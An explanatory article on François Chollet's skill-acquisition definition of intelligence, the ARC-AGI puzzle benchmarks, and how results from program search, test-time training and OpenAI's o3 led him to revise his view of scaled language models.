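# François Chollet on scaling and intelligence, and how the ARC benchmarks changed his view

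## What does Chollet mean by intelligence, and how does ARC test for it?

François Chollet is a French AI researcher who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and worked at Google until 2024. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Based on this definition, he has argued since 2019 that making AI models larger gives them more skills without making them more intelligent. He also built ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, to test AI systems for intelligence in this sense, and results on the later versions led him to change parts of his argument.

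The models in dispute are mostly large language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. In a phase called pretraining, developers set the weights by running the network over an enormous body of text and correcting them slightly after each prediction. Researchers found that prediction errors fall in a regular way as the network, the text and the computation grow, and they named these regularities scaling laws. The strategy based on these laws, called pretraining scaling, is to improve a language model by training a larger network on more data with more computation.

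Once training ends, a language model's weights normally stay fixed, and the same frozen network answers every question. Test-time adaptation is any method by which a model changes its behavior for the problem it is solving. The model may generate and check many candidate answers, reason at length before answering, or update its weights on the examples in the question. The reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 combine test-time adaptation with pretraining. In June 2024, before any of those models existed, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet what language models lacked, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet answered that a user prompts a frozen model and "the model is not actually learning anything on the fly."

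### Why a high score can mislead

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can presumably learn many other things, so it is reasonable to infer general ability from the skill. This inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have written the knowledge in or let it play more games than a human could in many lifetimes. Chollet writes that with unlimited priors (knowledge present at the start) or unlimited training data, experimenters can "buy" any level of skill, and the score then masks how well the system generalizes.

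His example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet argues that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks. A chess program, for example, is a product of its programmers' intelligence and need not have any of its own. Critics of AI have long been accused of moving the goalposts because, once a machine can do something, they say it never required intelligence. Chollet thinks this accusation mistakes a product of intelligence for the process that made it.

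Chollet ranks systems by how far they generalize beyond what they have already encountered. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every position does not generalize at all, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalization, or robustness, covers new cases of a known task, as when a classifier trained on labeled photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it has not seen. Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. A household robot that could enter a random kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalization extends to tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he attributed this ability to humans and possibly other intelligent species, and thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalization.

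A task can also be new to a program but familiar to its programmer. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy questions like those in human intelligence tests. Evans had worked out how to solve such questions and coded the method, so the test measured his ability rather than the program's. Chollet therefore asks for what he calls developer-aware generalization, meaning success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

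### The formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to what the system started with, what it went through and how far it had to generalize. With the subscripts dropped, the formal version runs:

I = average over tasks in the scope of [ w · θ · Σ p · G / (P + E) ]

The scope is the set of tasks used to compare systems. For each task, θ is the skill level the system has to reach, and w is a weight that puts different tasks on a common scale of value. The sum runs over curricula, the courses of training that would bring the system to that level, each with probability p.

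The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task at level θ. Priors, P, are the fraction of that program that the system already contains before training. Experience, E, is the sum, over the steps of training, of the information in the data that is relevant to the solution and new to the system. Generalization difficulty, G, is the fraction of the solution still missing given both the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations. If a perfect solution to the training situations already solves the test, G is zero and the task adds nothing to the total.

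To illustrate the terms with invented numbers, suppose the shortest program that plays a new card game acceptably is 1,000 bits long, and that w, θ and p all equal 1. Three systems end up playing equally well.

| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalization difficulty (G) | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B, a slow learner | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
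| C, with most of the strategy written in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |

Systems A, B and C end up playing equally well, so someone watching them would see no difference. A and B both start with 100 of the 1,000 bits. A picks up another 400 from a few games and works out the rest. B retains little of each game, so the same facts keep counting as new information, and it takes in 3,900 bits before it plays as well as A. By the formula, A is eight times as intelligent as B. C needs hardly any practice, but it ranks last because its developers worked out how to play and built that in.

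Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. They depend on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure computes it. Any program that produces the output sets an upper limit on that length, but a shorter one may exist. The formula takes differences and ratios of these lengths, so the estimate can be too high or too low. For a language model, one would also have to work out how much of the solution to a new task is already in its weights. In practice, the formula serves as a list of things that a fair test should control.

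Chollet defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the same terms, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize, the organization that now runs the benchmarks, contrasts this on its *ARC-AGI Series* page with the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. A system that learned to do most paid work by training on enough data could still fall short of Chollet's definition.

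### ARC-AGI-1

In the same 2019 paper, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. He tried to limit the role of priors and experience rather than measure them. Every task assumes the same few basic concepts, and each follows its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next.

Each task includes a few demonstration pairs, typically two to five according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to construct the output grid, including its dimensions. A nearly correct grid earns no credit. The original rules allowed three attempts per test input; later competitions allow two.

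Chollet calls these basic notions core knowledge priors, a term he takes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. They cover objects and their persistence, goal-directed action, counting, and simple geometry such as symmetry and connectedness. Children typically acquire them before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The public training tasks are meant to expose a test-taker to all of them. The tasks require no language and no facts about the world.

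*On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)*, a researcher's early summary of the paper, includes one of the simpler puzzles, in which colored objects drop to the bottom of the grid as if by gravity. In a small hypothetical version, the first demonstration shows a red bar two rows above the bottom edge, and in the output it lies on the edge. Two rules fit, "move everything down two rows" and "let everything fall". In the second demonstration, a blue square starts three rows up and also ends on the bottom edge, which eliminates the first rule. The test input is a six-by-six grid with a yellow L-shape near the top. The solver has to see the L as one object, keep its shape and color, and draw it resting on the bottom row.

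Guessing is hopeless, since a six-by-six grid in ten colors has 10^36 possible fillings. The approach that Chollet recommended was program synthesis, which means searching for a program that reproduces all the demonstration outputs and then running it on the test input. People manage without any such machinery. An average ARC-AGI-1 task takes a human about 30 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and Chollet told Patel that ordinary people had scored about 85 percent. (Patel pointed out that they were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, who may not be typical.)

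The corpus has 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet held back. The hidden tasks test developer-aware generalization, because a programmer who has never seen a task cannot write its solution into the system the way Evans did.

### Objections and replies

In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker likes Chollet's definition very much, but the other doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, and accepts only that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet wanted something narrower than the everyday notion. He complained that dictionary definitions give researchers nothing to measure, and he wanted a goal that could guide research. That is a fair reason to stipulate a meaning, but it limits what the definition can prove. If intelligence means efficiency at learning,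 then by definition a system does not become more intelligent just by having more skills. The definition cannot settle whether larger pretrained models also learn new things from fewer examples, which is a question of fact. Patel pressed Chollet on this point, claiming that they do.

Chollet deliberately defined intelligence relative to humans. He argued that human intelligence is general only across the problems humans meet, and that a test covering every problem in the universe would not be a sensible goal for AI. He concluded that the intelligence of two systems should be compared only if they start from sufficiently similar priors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use that rule to criticize the benchmark. They argue that a five-year-old effortlessly groups the cells of an ARC grid into shapes because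 of some 500 million years of evolution in visual processing, which language models have not had. Chollet told Patel that language models "for sure possess such knowledge" and fail for other reasons. An ARC score cannot settle whether the models have this knowledge.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to the absence of language in ARC as well. ARC Prize defends it because English is a cultural artifact, and tasks in English would disadvantage people who do not speak it and any AI not trained on large amounts of text. Arkoudas and Batzoglou reply that all humans share the faculty of language itself. They add that psychologists divide fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) into deductive, quantitative and inductive parts, and that ARC tests only the last. Their objection seems right if ARC is supposed to measure "general" intelligence. It is weaker against a more modest use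 of ARC, as a set of problems that people solved easily and the large models of its first years did not.

A language model usually receives an ARC grid as a string of digits and brackets, and Patel observed that a person would struggle with the string too. Chollet replied that the grids are small, use only ten symbols and flatten easily into sequences, which language models process well. He added that a language model given further training on some ARC tasks can solve small variations of them, so it can evidently read the input. He said that models fail on other ARC tasks because those tasks are unfamiliar.

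The experiments partly support each of them. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 simple tasks from plain text, largely because it lost track of objects whose cells fell on different lines. It did much better when the input described the objects directly. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model describe each image in a puzzle separately, so that no hint about the rule could pass from one image to the next. The same model then solved the puzzle with those descriptions added. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller and simpler ARC-style puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose from 8 to 20 percent. They also read through the models' reasoning and traced about 80 percent of the failures to perception.

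So failing an ARC-style puzzle is weak evidence that a model failed to reason, at least if the model works from pictures. But GPT-4o still missed four of five Mini-ARC puzzles after the help, and Wang and colleagues did not test ARC-AGI-1 itself. Earlier work also mostly gave models the grids as text rather than pictures, according to *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), because text specifies the value of every cell, while models that see a 20-by-20 grid as an image often confuse a cell with its neighbors.

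The objection Chollet answers least well is that a percentage score on ARC does not measure the quantity in his formula. The score doesn't account for priors, experience or cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, reports systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The tasks are also all of one type. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that each has exactly one correct output and can be solved with the simplest rule that fits, which is seldom true of problems outside a test. By June 2026 this had become a standard worry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

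Chollet conceded much of this when he published the corpus. He had not quantified how much generalization the hidden tasks demand, and he had no evidence that ARC scores correlate with scores on established tests of human intelligence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou knew of no such evidence seven years later. Chollet also acknowledged that a thousand tasks might be too few and share too many ideas, that all-or-nothing scoring was crude, and that the tasks might not capture core knowledge well.

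Chollet also acknowledged that a system could beat ARC without the ability the test was built to detect. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes one way, in which developers generate huge numbers of grid patterns and pay people to label those that make sense, so that a high score would reflect the labelers' intelligence. Chollet had described another to Patel the year before, which was to train a model on millions of puzzles similar to ARC's and rely on some overlap with the hidden ones. He conceded that this might work, but he would count it as memorization whatever the score, and no one could tell from the score alone that it had been used.

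## Why did he argue until 2024 that scaled language models memorize rather than generalize?

Chollet used "memorization" to cover both reciting text and applying learned methods. If a model had learned how to solve fraction problems and applied the method to new numbers, he still counted that as memory, because the model already had the method before it was given the question. He made this argument most fully in his June 2024 interview with Patel.

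### A store of small programs

In his October 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet compared a language model to a database of millions of "vector programs". A vector program is an operation that the network has learned to perform on the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. A prompt acts as a search query that selects an operation, such as rewriting a passage as verse, and supplies the text to run it on. Because the database is continuous, a slightly different prompt selects a slightly different operation, and the model can blend what it has stored.

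Patel tested this view on a question from GSM8K, a set of school math problems on which models scored about 95 percent. A class has 30 students. One-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, so how many are some other age? The solver subtracts 6, 10 and 3 from 30 and gets 11. Patel thought this took reasoning. Chollet answered that "reasoning" covers two things. One is recognizing the type of problem, recalling a template for it and filling in the numbers, which he called "program fetching". The other is building a new template on the spot from pieces of old ones when none fits, and he thought language models were very poor at that.

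He did not dispute the scaling laws, but he questioned what was improving. If a model can pass the tests with a finite set of stored templates, a model that stores more of them will score higher without being any better at building new ones. He told Patel that in scaling up a model, "you are not increasing the intelligence of the system one bit."

Chollet's examples were familiar problems that models got wrong after a small change. In a Caesar cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw". Chollet said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine, although the procedure is the same. In a talk in August 2024, he recalled that for some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. A trick question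 in which both weigh one kilo is common online, and the model gave the answer to that question instead. Developers had since fixed the error, but he thought they were fixing such errors one query at a time.

These cases show that success on the standard version of a problem proves little. They are weaker evidence that the model has no general procedure, because one that was unreliable on rare inputs would produce the same errors. Chollet gave Patel no error rates for the cipher, and Patel said that people also do worse on unfamiliar cases.

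Chollet thought developers couldn't simply train a model on everything, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing. Many insects get by on evolved instincts, which work as long as their surroundings stay much the same, but humans face situations that neither they nor their ancestors have met. He granted that memorization could automate many jobs, possibly most of them, wherever the work doesn't change.

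Under Patel's questioning, Chollet's claim turned out to be milder than "memorize rather than generalize." He agreed that language models generalize to some degree, because a network has a limited number of weights and has to compress what it learns into reusable pieces. He also agreed that larger models pick up new patterns from fewer examples, provided the patterns resemble what they already know. But he denied that this could grow into an ability to handle anything. He argued that a neural network is a curve fitted to data and works only close to that data, which is local generalization.

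For anything beyond that, he looked to program synthesis, which can find a general rule from one or two examples. Its weakness is the number of programs to try. With only 100 basic operations, there are 10 billion possible five-step sequences. Years earlier, Chollet had proposed a remedy, which was to use a neural network to select the programs worth trying.

### Patel's replies

Patel's main counterexample came from Google, where Chollet then worked. Researchers there had given Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate it. Patel took this as proof that pretraining had made the model better at learning new things. Chollet said he would assume that the model had found a suitable template somewhere in its vast training data. He offered no evidence for that, though it isn't far-fetched, since languages share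 a lot of structure. He put more weight on the argument that a model able to learn like this should find ARC easy.

Patel also objected to Chollet's use of the word "memorize." Nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorized algebra, he argued, yet Chollet said this of models with the same skill. When a model handled something new, Patel complained, "then you just call it interpolation." The complaint has force because outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, so Chollet could suppose after almost any success that the data had contained a template. ARC mattered to the argument because Chollet had committed to it as a test in advance.

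How far had he committed himself? Patel asked whether a score of 80 percent within a year would put language models on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, if developers had not trained the model to anticipate the hidden tasks. He was skeptical that it would happen. (OpenAI's o3 passed 80 percent six months later, using a great deal of computation.)

Patel expected scores on ARC to rise as they had on MMLU and MATH, slowly for a while and then quickly toward the maximum. He said his friends who believed in scaling agreed with Chollet that pretraining alone was not enough and that models needed some slower, more deliberate way of working through a problem. They expected this to be fairly easy to add to a large model, which already had the knowledge. Chollet thought this ability would be hard to build, whereas knowledge was easy. He said several times that such questions were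 empirical.

### What the early scores showed

The first public competition on ARC-AGI-1 was held in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 913 teams entered, and the winner solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by brute-force search over a library of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry based on deep learning scored above 1 percent. GPT-3, prompted directly, scored 0 percent on the public evaluation tasks.

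Over the next four years, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, according to *ARC-AGI-2*. In 2024 GPT-4o scored 5 percent on the semi-private evaluation set, 100 tasks that ARC Prize keeps off the public web and uses to test commercial models. The 2020 winner scored 17 percent on the same set. Chollet and colleagues concluded from these results that AI systems had been getting bigger while their generality stayed "roughly static".

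That reading fits GPT-4o better than it fits some of its rivals. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also prompted directly, scored 14 percent on the semi-private set. On the public tasks, GPT-3 scored 0 percent, GPT-4o 9 percent and Claude 21 percent. Some of the public gain may come from models having seen those tasks on the web, but this explains less of Claude's 14 percent on the semi-private tasks, which were not posted there. Scores did improve, though slowly for the money spent.

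Low scores could also reflect trouble reading grids, which earlier experiments had found in GPT-4. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, using two small open models (Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B), two larger ones (Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-3 70B), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They used 100 of the easier public training tasks, so their scores are higher than the official ones. GPT-4o solved 19 percent, and no other model in the main comparison solved more than 9 percent. On 50 of the tasks, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 18 percent and GPT-4o solved 16 percent. GPT-4o solved only one of the 100 tasks when it received the grids only as images and answered in text, although Patel had suggested that models able to process images would do much better.

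Wu and colleagues then broke the puzzles down into six basic operations and wrote 100 simple tasks for each. GPT-4o recolored a shape correctly in 98 percent of tasks and filled in an enclosed area in 96 percent, but it moved a shape correctly in only 13 percent, copied one in 15 percent and mirrored a grid in 12 percent. When the researchers described the grids in words and coordinates instead of rows of digits, its score rose from 13 to 53 percent for moving and from 15 to 40 percent for copying. It also did better on smaller grids. GPT-4o did about twice as well when the mirror image belonged on the right of the original as when it belonged on the left. A language model writes each row from left to right, so when the mirror image belongs on the left, it has to write the reflection before the shape it reflects.

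These results fit badly with Chollet's claim in his August 2024 talk that only familiarity matters. Moving a shape is about as familiar as a puzzle rule can be, and the rule is the same on small and large grids. Wu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models rely on pattern recognition and memory. Part of their evidence was that GPT-4o solved only 2 percent of tasks that required both moving and copying, which they took as a sign that it can't combine operations. But a model that succeeds at one operation 13 percent of the time and at the other 15 percent would get both right about 2 percent of the time if the errors were independent, so the score isn't evidence of any extra difficulty in combining them.

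Chollet's claim still holds, but in a weaker form. With the grids described in words, GPT-4o still failed at nearly half of the moves and more than half of the copies, so the format alone doesn't explain its failures. But a 5 percent score on ARC reflects both weak reasoning and difficulty handling grids, and it couldn't show how much of a model's success elsewhere came from memorization. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same family in these tests, but they were still not good at the puzzles.

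### OpenAI and the prize

Chollet called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI and believed that the field had stopped looking for alternatives. In June 2024 he told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI "by quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". He blamed OpenAI's decision to stop publishing its frontier research, which other laboratories followed, and the excitement over ChatGPT-style models, which drew money and researchers away from other ideas.

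The number was a guess, and he did not say how he reached it. He also assumed that investment in language models was a diversion from AGI, which is the point in dispute. If the models turn out to be a component of AGI, as his own hybrid proposal allowed, much of that investment was useful. His complaint about secrecy does not depend on that assumption, and Mike Knoop, who took part in the interview, made the same complaint about Google's Gemini papers.

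Knoop had co-founded Zapier, which makes software for automating office work. He and Chollet announced ARC Prize in the same interview, with more than a million dollars in prizes. The largest share would go to the first team to reach 85 percent on the private tasks. Knoop told Patel that this share was $500,000, while a later account by Chollet and colleagues put it at $600,000. Knoop called 85 percent the lower bound of average human performance. Winners had to publish their code, in keeping with Chollet's complaint about secrecy.

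The contest ran on Kaggle from June 11 to November 10, 2024. Each entry had 12 hours on a single P100, an older graphics processor, to attempt 100 private tasks without internet access. This allowed about seven minutes per task, and the computing cost roughly $10 per entry. Patel pointed out that these limits excluded the largest models, which were the most important ones for testing scaling. ARC Prize also ran a second leaderboard for commercial models on the semi-private set, where entrants could spend up to $10,000.

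### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, began working on ARC a few days before Patel recorded the interview, because a colleague was sure that language models could do better. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes his method. For each puzzle, he showed GPT-4o the grids as images and in several text formats, along with worked examples of careful reasoning, and had it write about 5,000 Python programs that might implement the rule. He ran each program on the demonstration inputs, showed GPT-4o the outputs of the 12 most promising incorrect programs, and collected about 3,000 attempted corrections. He then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced every demonstration.

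He reached 50 percent on a sample of 100 public tasks, compared with 37 percent without the corrections. Without them, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. A version of the method scored 43 percent when ARC Prize tested it on hidden tasks. According to ARC Prize, that version used 2,048 programs per task.

Greenblatt concluded that language models can learn while answering. He argued that a score like his requires some learning on each puzzle, and that choosing among several thousand programs is not itself learning. If GPT-4o had learned nothing from the demonstrations, it would have been writing close to random Python, and a few thousand random programs would almost never include the right one. He judged GPT-4o's learning to be real but much weaker than a person's. He expected ARC to be one more benchmark that "just gets solved by scale".

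Chollet and colleagues classified Greenblatt's result as program synthesis guided by deep learning, the hybrid that Chollet had recommended since 2019. GPT-4o scored 5 percent alone and 43 percent with a search that used a Python interpreter to check candidate programs. That supports Chollet's view that the frozen model lacked something. But Greenblatt's work took six days, and if a language model with a Python interpreter counts as the new paradigm, that paradigm was a fairly small addition, as Patel's friends had predicted.

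Greenblatt's six days of work complicate the argument for both sides, because he wrote the worked examples and designed the formats with ARC in mind, so some of the credit for the score is his. The success of brute-force search raises a further doubt about his first claim. By November a contestant called alijs had reached 40 percent on the private tasks with no language model, and the combined entries of 2020 had already solved 49 percent. Greenblatt saw this problem and replied that it applies much less to a method that tries a few thousand programs than to an exhaustive search. The results are also awkward for Chollet, because if blind search can solve nearly half the benchmark, those tasks do not require the ability he built it to test.

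### Test-time training

The ARChitects won the main contest using test-time training, which Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman had brought to ARC in 2023. For each puzzle, the system makes altered copies of the demonstrations, for example by rotating the grids or swapping colors. It then briefly trains a copy of the model on these, so that the weights shift toward the rule of that puzzle. The adjusted copy predicts the output grid, and the system returns to the original model for the next puzzle. The ARChitects used a model with about 8 billion weights and preferred answers that stayed the same when they altered the puzzle.

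The table shows the main scores on hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues reported these scores, except for the semi-private scores of the 2020 winner and the ARChitects, which come from *ARC-AGI-2*.

| Entry | Method | Private set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | Brute-force program search | 20% | 17% |
| alijs | Brute-force program search | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | Direct prompting | – | 5% |
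| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct prompting | – | 14% |
| Greenblatt | GPT-4o writing programs | – | 43% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Test-time training | – | 47.5% |
| The ARChitects | Test-time training | 53.5% | 56% |
| MindsAI | Test-time training | 55.5% | – |

MindsAI, Cole's team, had the highest score in the contest but declined to publish its code, so the ARChitects took first prize. Nobody reached 85 percent. The best entry on the second leaderboard, by Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6 percent, close to the contest's top score, with about a thousand times the computing budget. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that better methods mattered more than computing power.

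Chollet had told Patel that Cole's model would score only 1 or 2 percent without the training at test time. This is the best evidence for his position in the episode. A small model that adapted to each puzzle did far better than GPT-4o, which did not adapt its weights, so scale plainly did not explain the difference. Chollet and colleagues added that no system that predicts the grid directly with fixed weights had scored above 11 percent. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own 14 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the winners scored far higher than either.

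Teams had also trained the winning models beforehand on many artificial ARC-style puzzles, including one collection of 400,000, and on a generator that produces endless new versions of the 400 public training tasks. Chollet counted such training as memorization, but he still praised Cole's method to Patel because of what it did at test time. Training beforehand seems to achieve little by itself. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on the 400 public evaluation tasks, without any adaptation to individual puzzles, its score rose from 5 to 9 percent. But they used only a thousandth as much data as the collection of 400,000 contains, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the winners' success came from training beforehand.

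Believers in scaling could also count test-time training as support for their view, because it uses a pretrained language model and the standard training procedure. Chollet himself described it as a shallow recombination of the many building blocks that pretraining had put into the weights. He placed it at one end of a spectrum, with brute-force program search at the other, and expected the best systems to lie between them.

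By December 2024, Chollet and colleagues expected every frontier AI system to adopt program synthesis or a similar search at test time within one to two years. They warned that a score would then mean little unless the cost of achieving it was also known, because any search does better with more computation. They estimated that Greenblatt's approach could reach 85 percent if it wrote and checked about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

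## What did o3 and ARC-AGI-2 lead him to revise?

OpenAI presented a system of roughly this kind the same month. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that a preview version of o3, a successor to o1, solved 75.7 percent of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks within the $10,000 limit. It solved 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation.

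o3 made 6 attempts at each task in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one. ARC Prize now puts the cost at $26 and $4,560 per task, based on the price of a later model, o3-pro. *ARC-AGI-2* gives estimates of $200 and $20,000. At $200 per task, even the cheaper run would have exceeded the $10,000 limit. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training tasks. Those tasks are meant for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without them, so it could not tell how much they had helped.

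The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, had tuned it for chat, and allowed less computation per question. It scored 41 percent at the low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium. At the high setting it timed out on most tasks, though ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (June 2025) reported that a later run reached 60.8 percent. Because several things changed at once, the lower scores don't show how much training on ARC had helped the earlier model.

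### What he conceded and what he kept

Chollet called the December result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, arguably approaching human level on ARC. In February 2024 he had written that language models "work via memorization and interpolation", but in January 2025 he wrote that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has "non-zero fluid intelligence". The programmer Simon Willison reproduces both statements on his blog, in *10 posts tagged “francois-chollet”*.

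He kept his claim about pretraining scaling. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote in December. Later scores support him. GPT-4.5, a far larger model that did not reason at length before answering, reached only about 10 percent on ARC-AGI-1, according to the news site The Decoder's report on one of his 2025 talks. Two other models of that type, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, scored about 5 percent.

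He also denied that o3 was AGI. Even with the larger budget, it failed about 9 percent of the public tasks, including some that people find very easy. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### Did o3 search for programs?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Chollet hypothesized that o3 treats each chain as a program written in ordinary language and searches for one that solves the task. He supposed that a second model evaluates the partial chains so that o3 can abandon bad ones and extend good ones, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero explores possible moves in a board game. In the puzzle with falling shapes, for instance, o3 might first try "move everything down two rows", reject it because it doesn't fit the second demonstration, and go back to try "let everything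 fall".

In this account, Chollet kept his picture of a language model as a store of small programs. Pretraining supplied the programs, and the search combined them into new ones. He could therefore see o3 as a form of the program synthesis he had long recommended, though he noted two differences. A computer cannot execute a program written in English and check the output, so another model has to evaluate the program, and it may do so badly when the task is unfamiliar. And o3 relied on examples of reasoning that people had written and labeled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

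Chollet called all this speculation, and OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked. ARC Prize's figures suggest a simpler explanation, at least for the jump from 75.7 to 87.5 percent. The cheaper run produced 33.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the expensive one 5.7 billion. Both totals work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt at a task. The extra money therefore went to more attempts of the same length, not a deeper search within each. In its June 2025 review, ARC Prize described this technique as running many chains in parallel and choosing an answer by vote or consensus. It added that OpenAI had instructed it to set the number of samples separately for the o3 preview.

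It is harder to tell what happened inside each attempt. A text of 56,000 tokens could record a guided search, or it could come from a language model that reasons at length and sometimes notices its own mistakes. Some puzzles also need little exploration. *ARC Prize 2025* describes an ARC-AGI-1 task on which Google's more deliberate Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96, which leaves little room for a search.

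### A change of mind or a consistent reading?

On pretraining, Chollet was consistent. He could fairly say that o3 succeeded by adding what he had said was missing.

Chollet had been wrong about how hard the addition would be to build. Six months after he told Patel it would be difficult, OpenAI demonstrated it in a system built on a language model, much as Patel's friends had expected.

He also gave less weight to a high score on ARC-AGI-1 once a model had achieved one. He had told Patel that a score of 80 percent would "quite possibly" put language models on track for AGI. After o3 passed that mark, he described the benchmark as the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible, and said that passing it reveals little about how intelligent a system is. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a system can be on track for AGI and still be far from it. ARC Prize had also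 said repeatedly during 2024 that the benchmark was not a test for AGI.

A harder objection is that o3 may simply be a language model that OpenAI trained further and ran for longer. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, doubted that o3 still counted as a language model, because it seemed to be doing more than predicting the next token. Chollet wrote the same day that the result "proves that architecture is everything", but he did not know the architecture. If o3 was a language model with more training and more computation per question, believers in scaling could claim the result too, because developers can scale up both. Chollet's claim that pretraining alone was not enough would still hold, but his broader contrast between scale and new ideas would be much less clear.

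By January 2026 he had a fuller account. In *ARC Prize 2025*, he and his colleagues compared the invention of chain-of-thought reasoning to that of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They wrote that reasoning systems can reliably automate any type of task if the pretraining data covers it well enough and some signal shows whether an answer is right. They did not think human reasoning depends on knowledge in this way. They still considered machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" to be science fiction.

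Chollet revised his 2024 argument to accept that models could adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they had learned, but only within domains they knew. He also gave pretraining a larger role than his earlier description of language models as an "off-ramp" suggests, because pretraining supplies the knowledge that reasoning draws on.

### A harder set of puzzles

Chollet began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, well before o3, and it came out in March 2025. It keeps the colored grids and demonstration pairs of ARC-AGI-1. The main change is that most tasks combine several ideas, while an ARC-AGI-1 task often needed only one.

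In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the colored objects and fit each into the hole of matching shape. In others, each step depends on the previous step's result, so the solver cannot skip to the final position. Some rules depend on context. For example, the color of a shape's outline may determine whether the shape goes in the left or right stack. Other tasks define their own symbols, such as a colored rectangle whose number of holes indicates which shapes should take its color. The designers also tried to exclude tasks that a brute-force search could solve.

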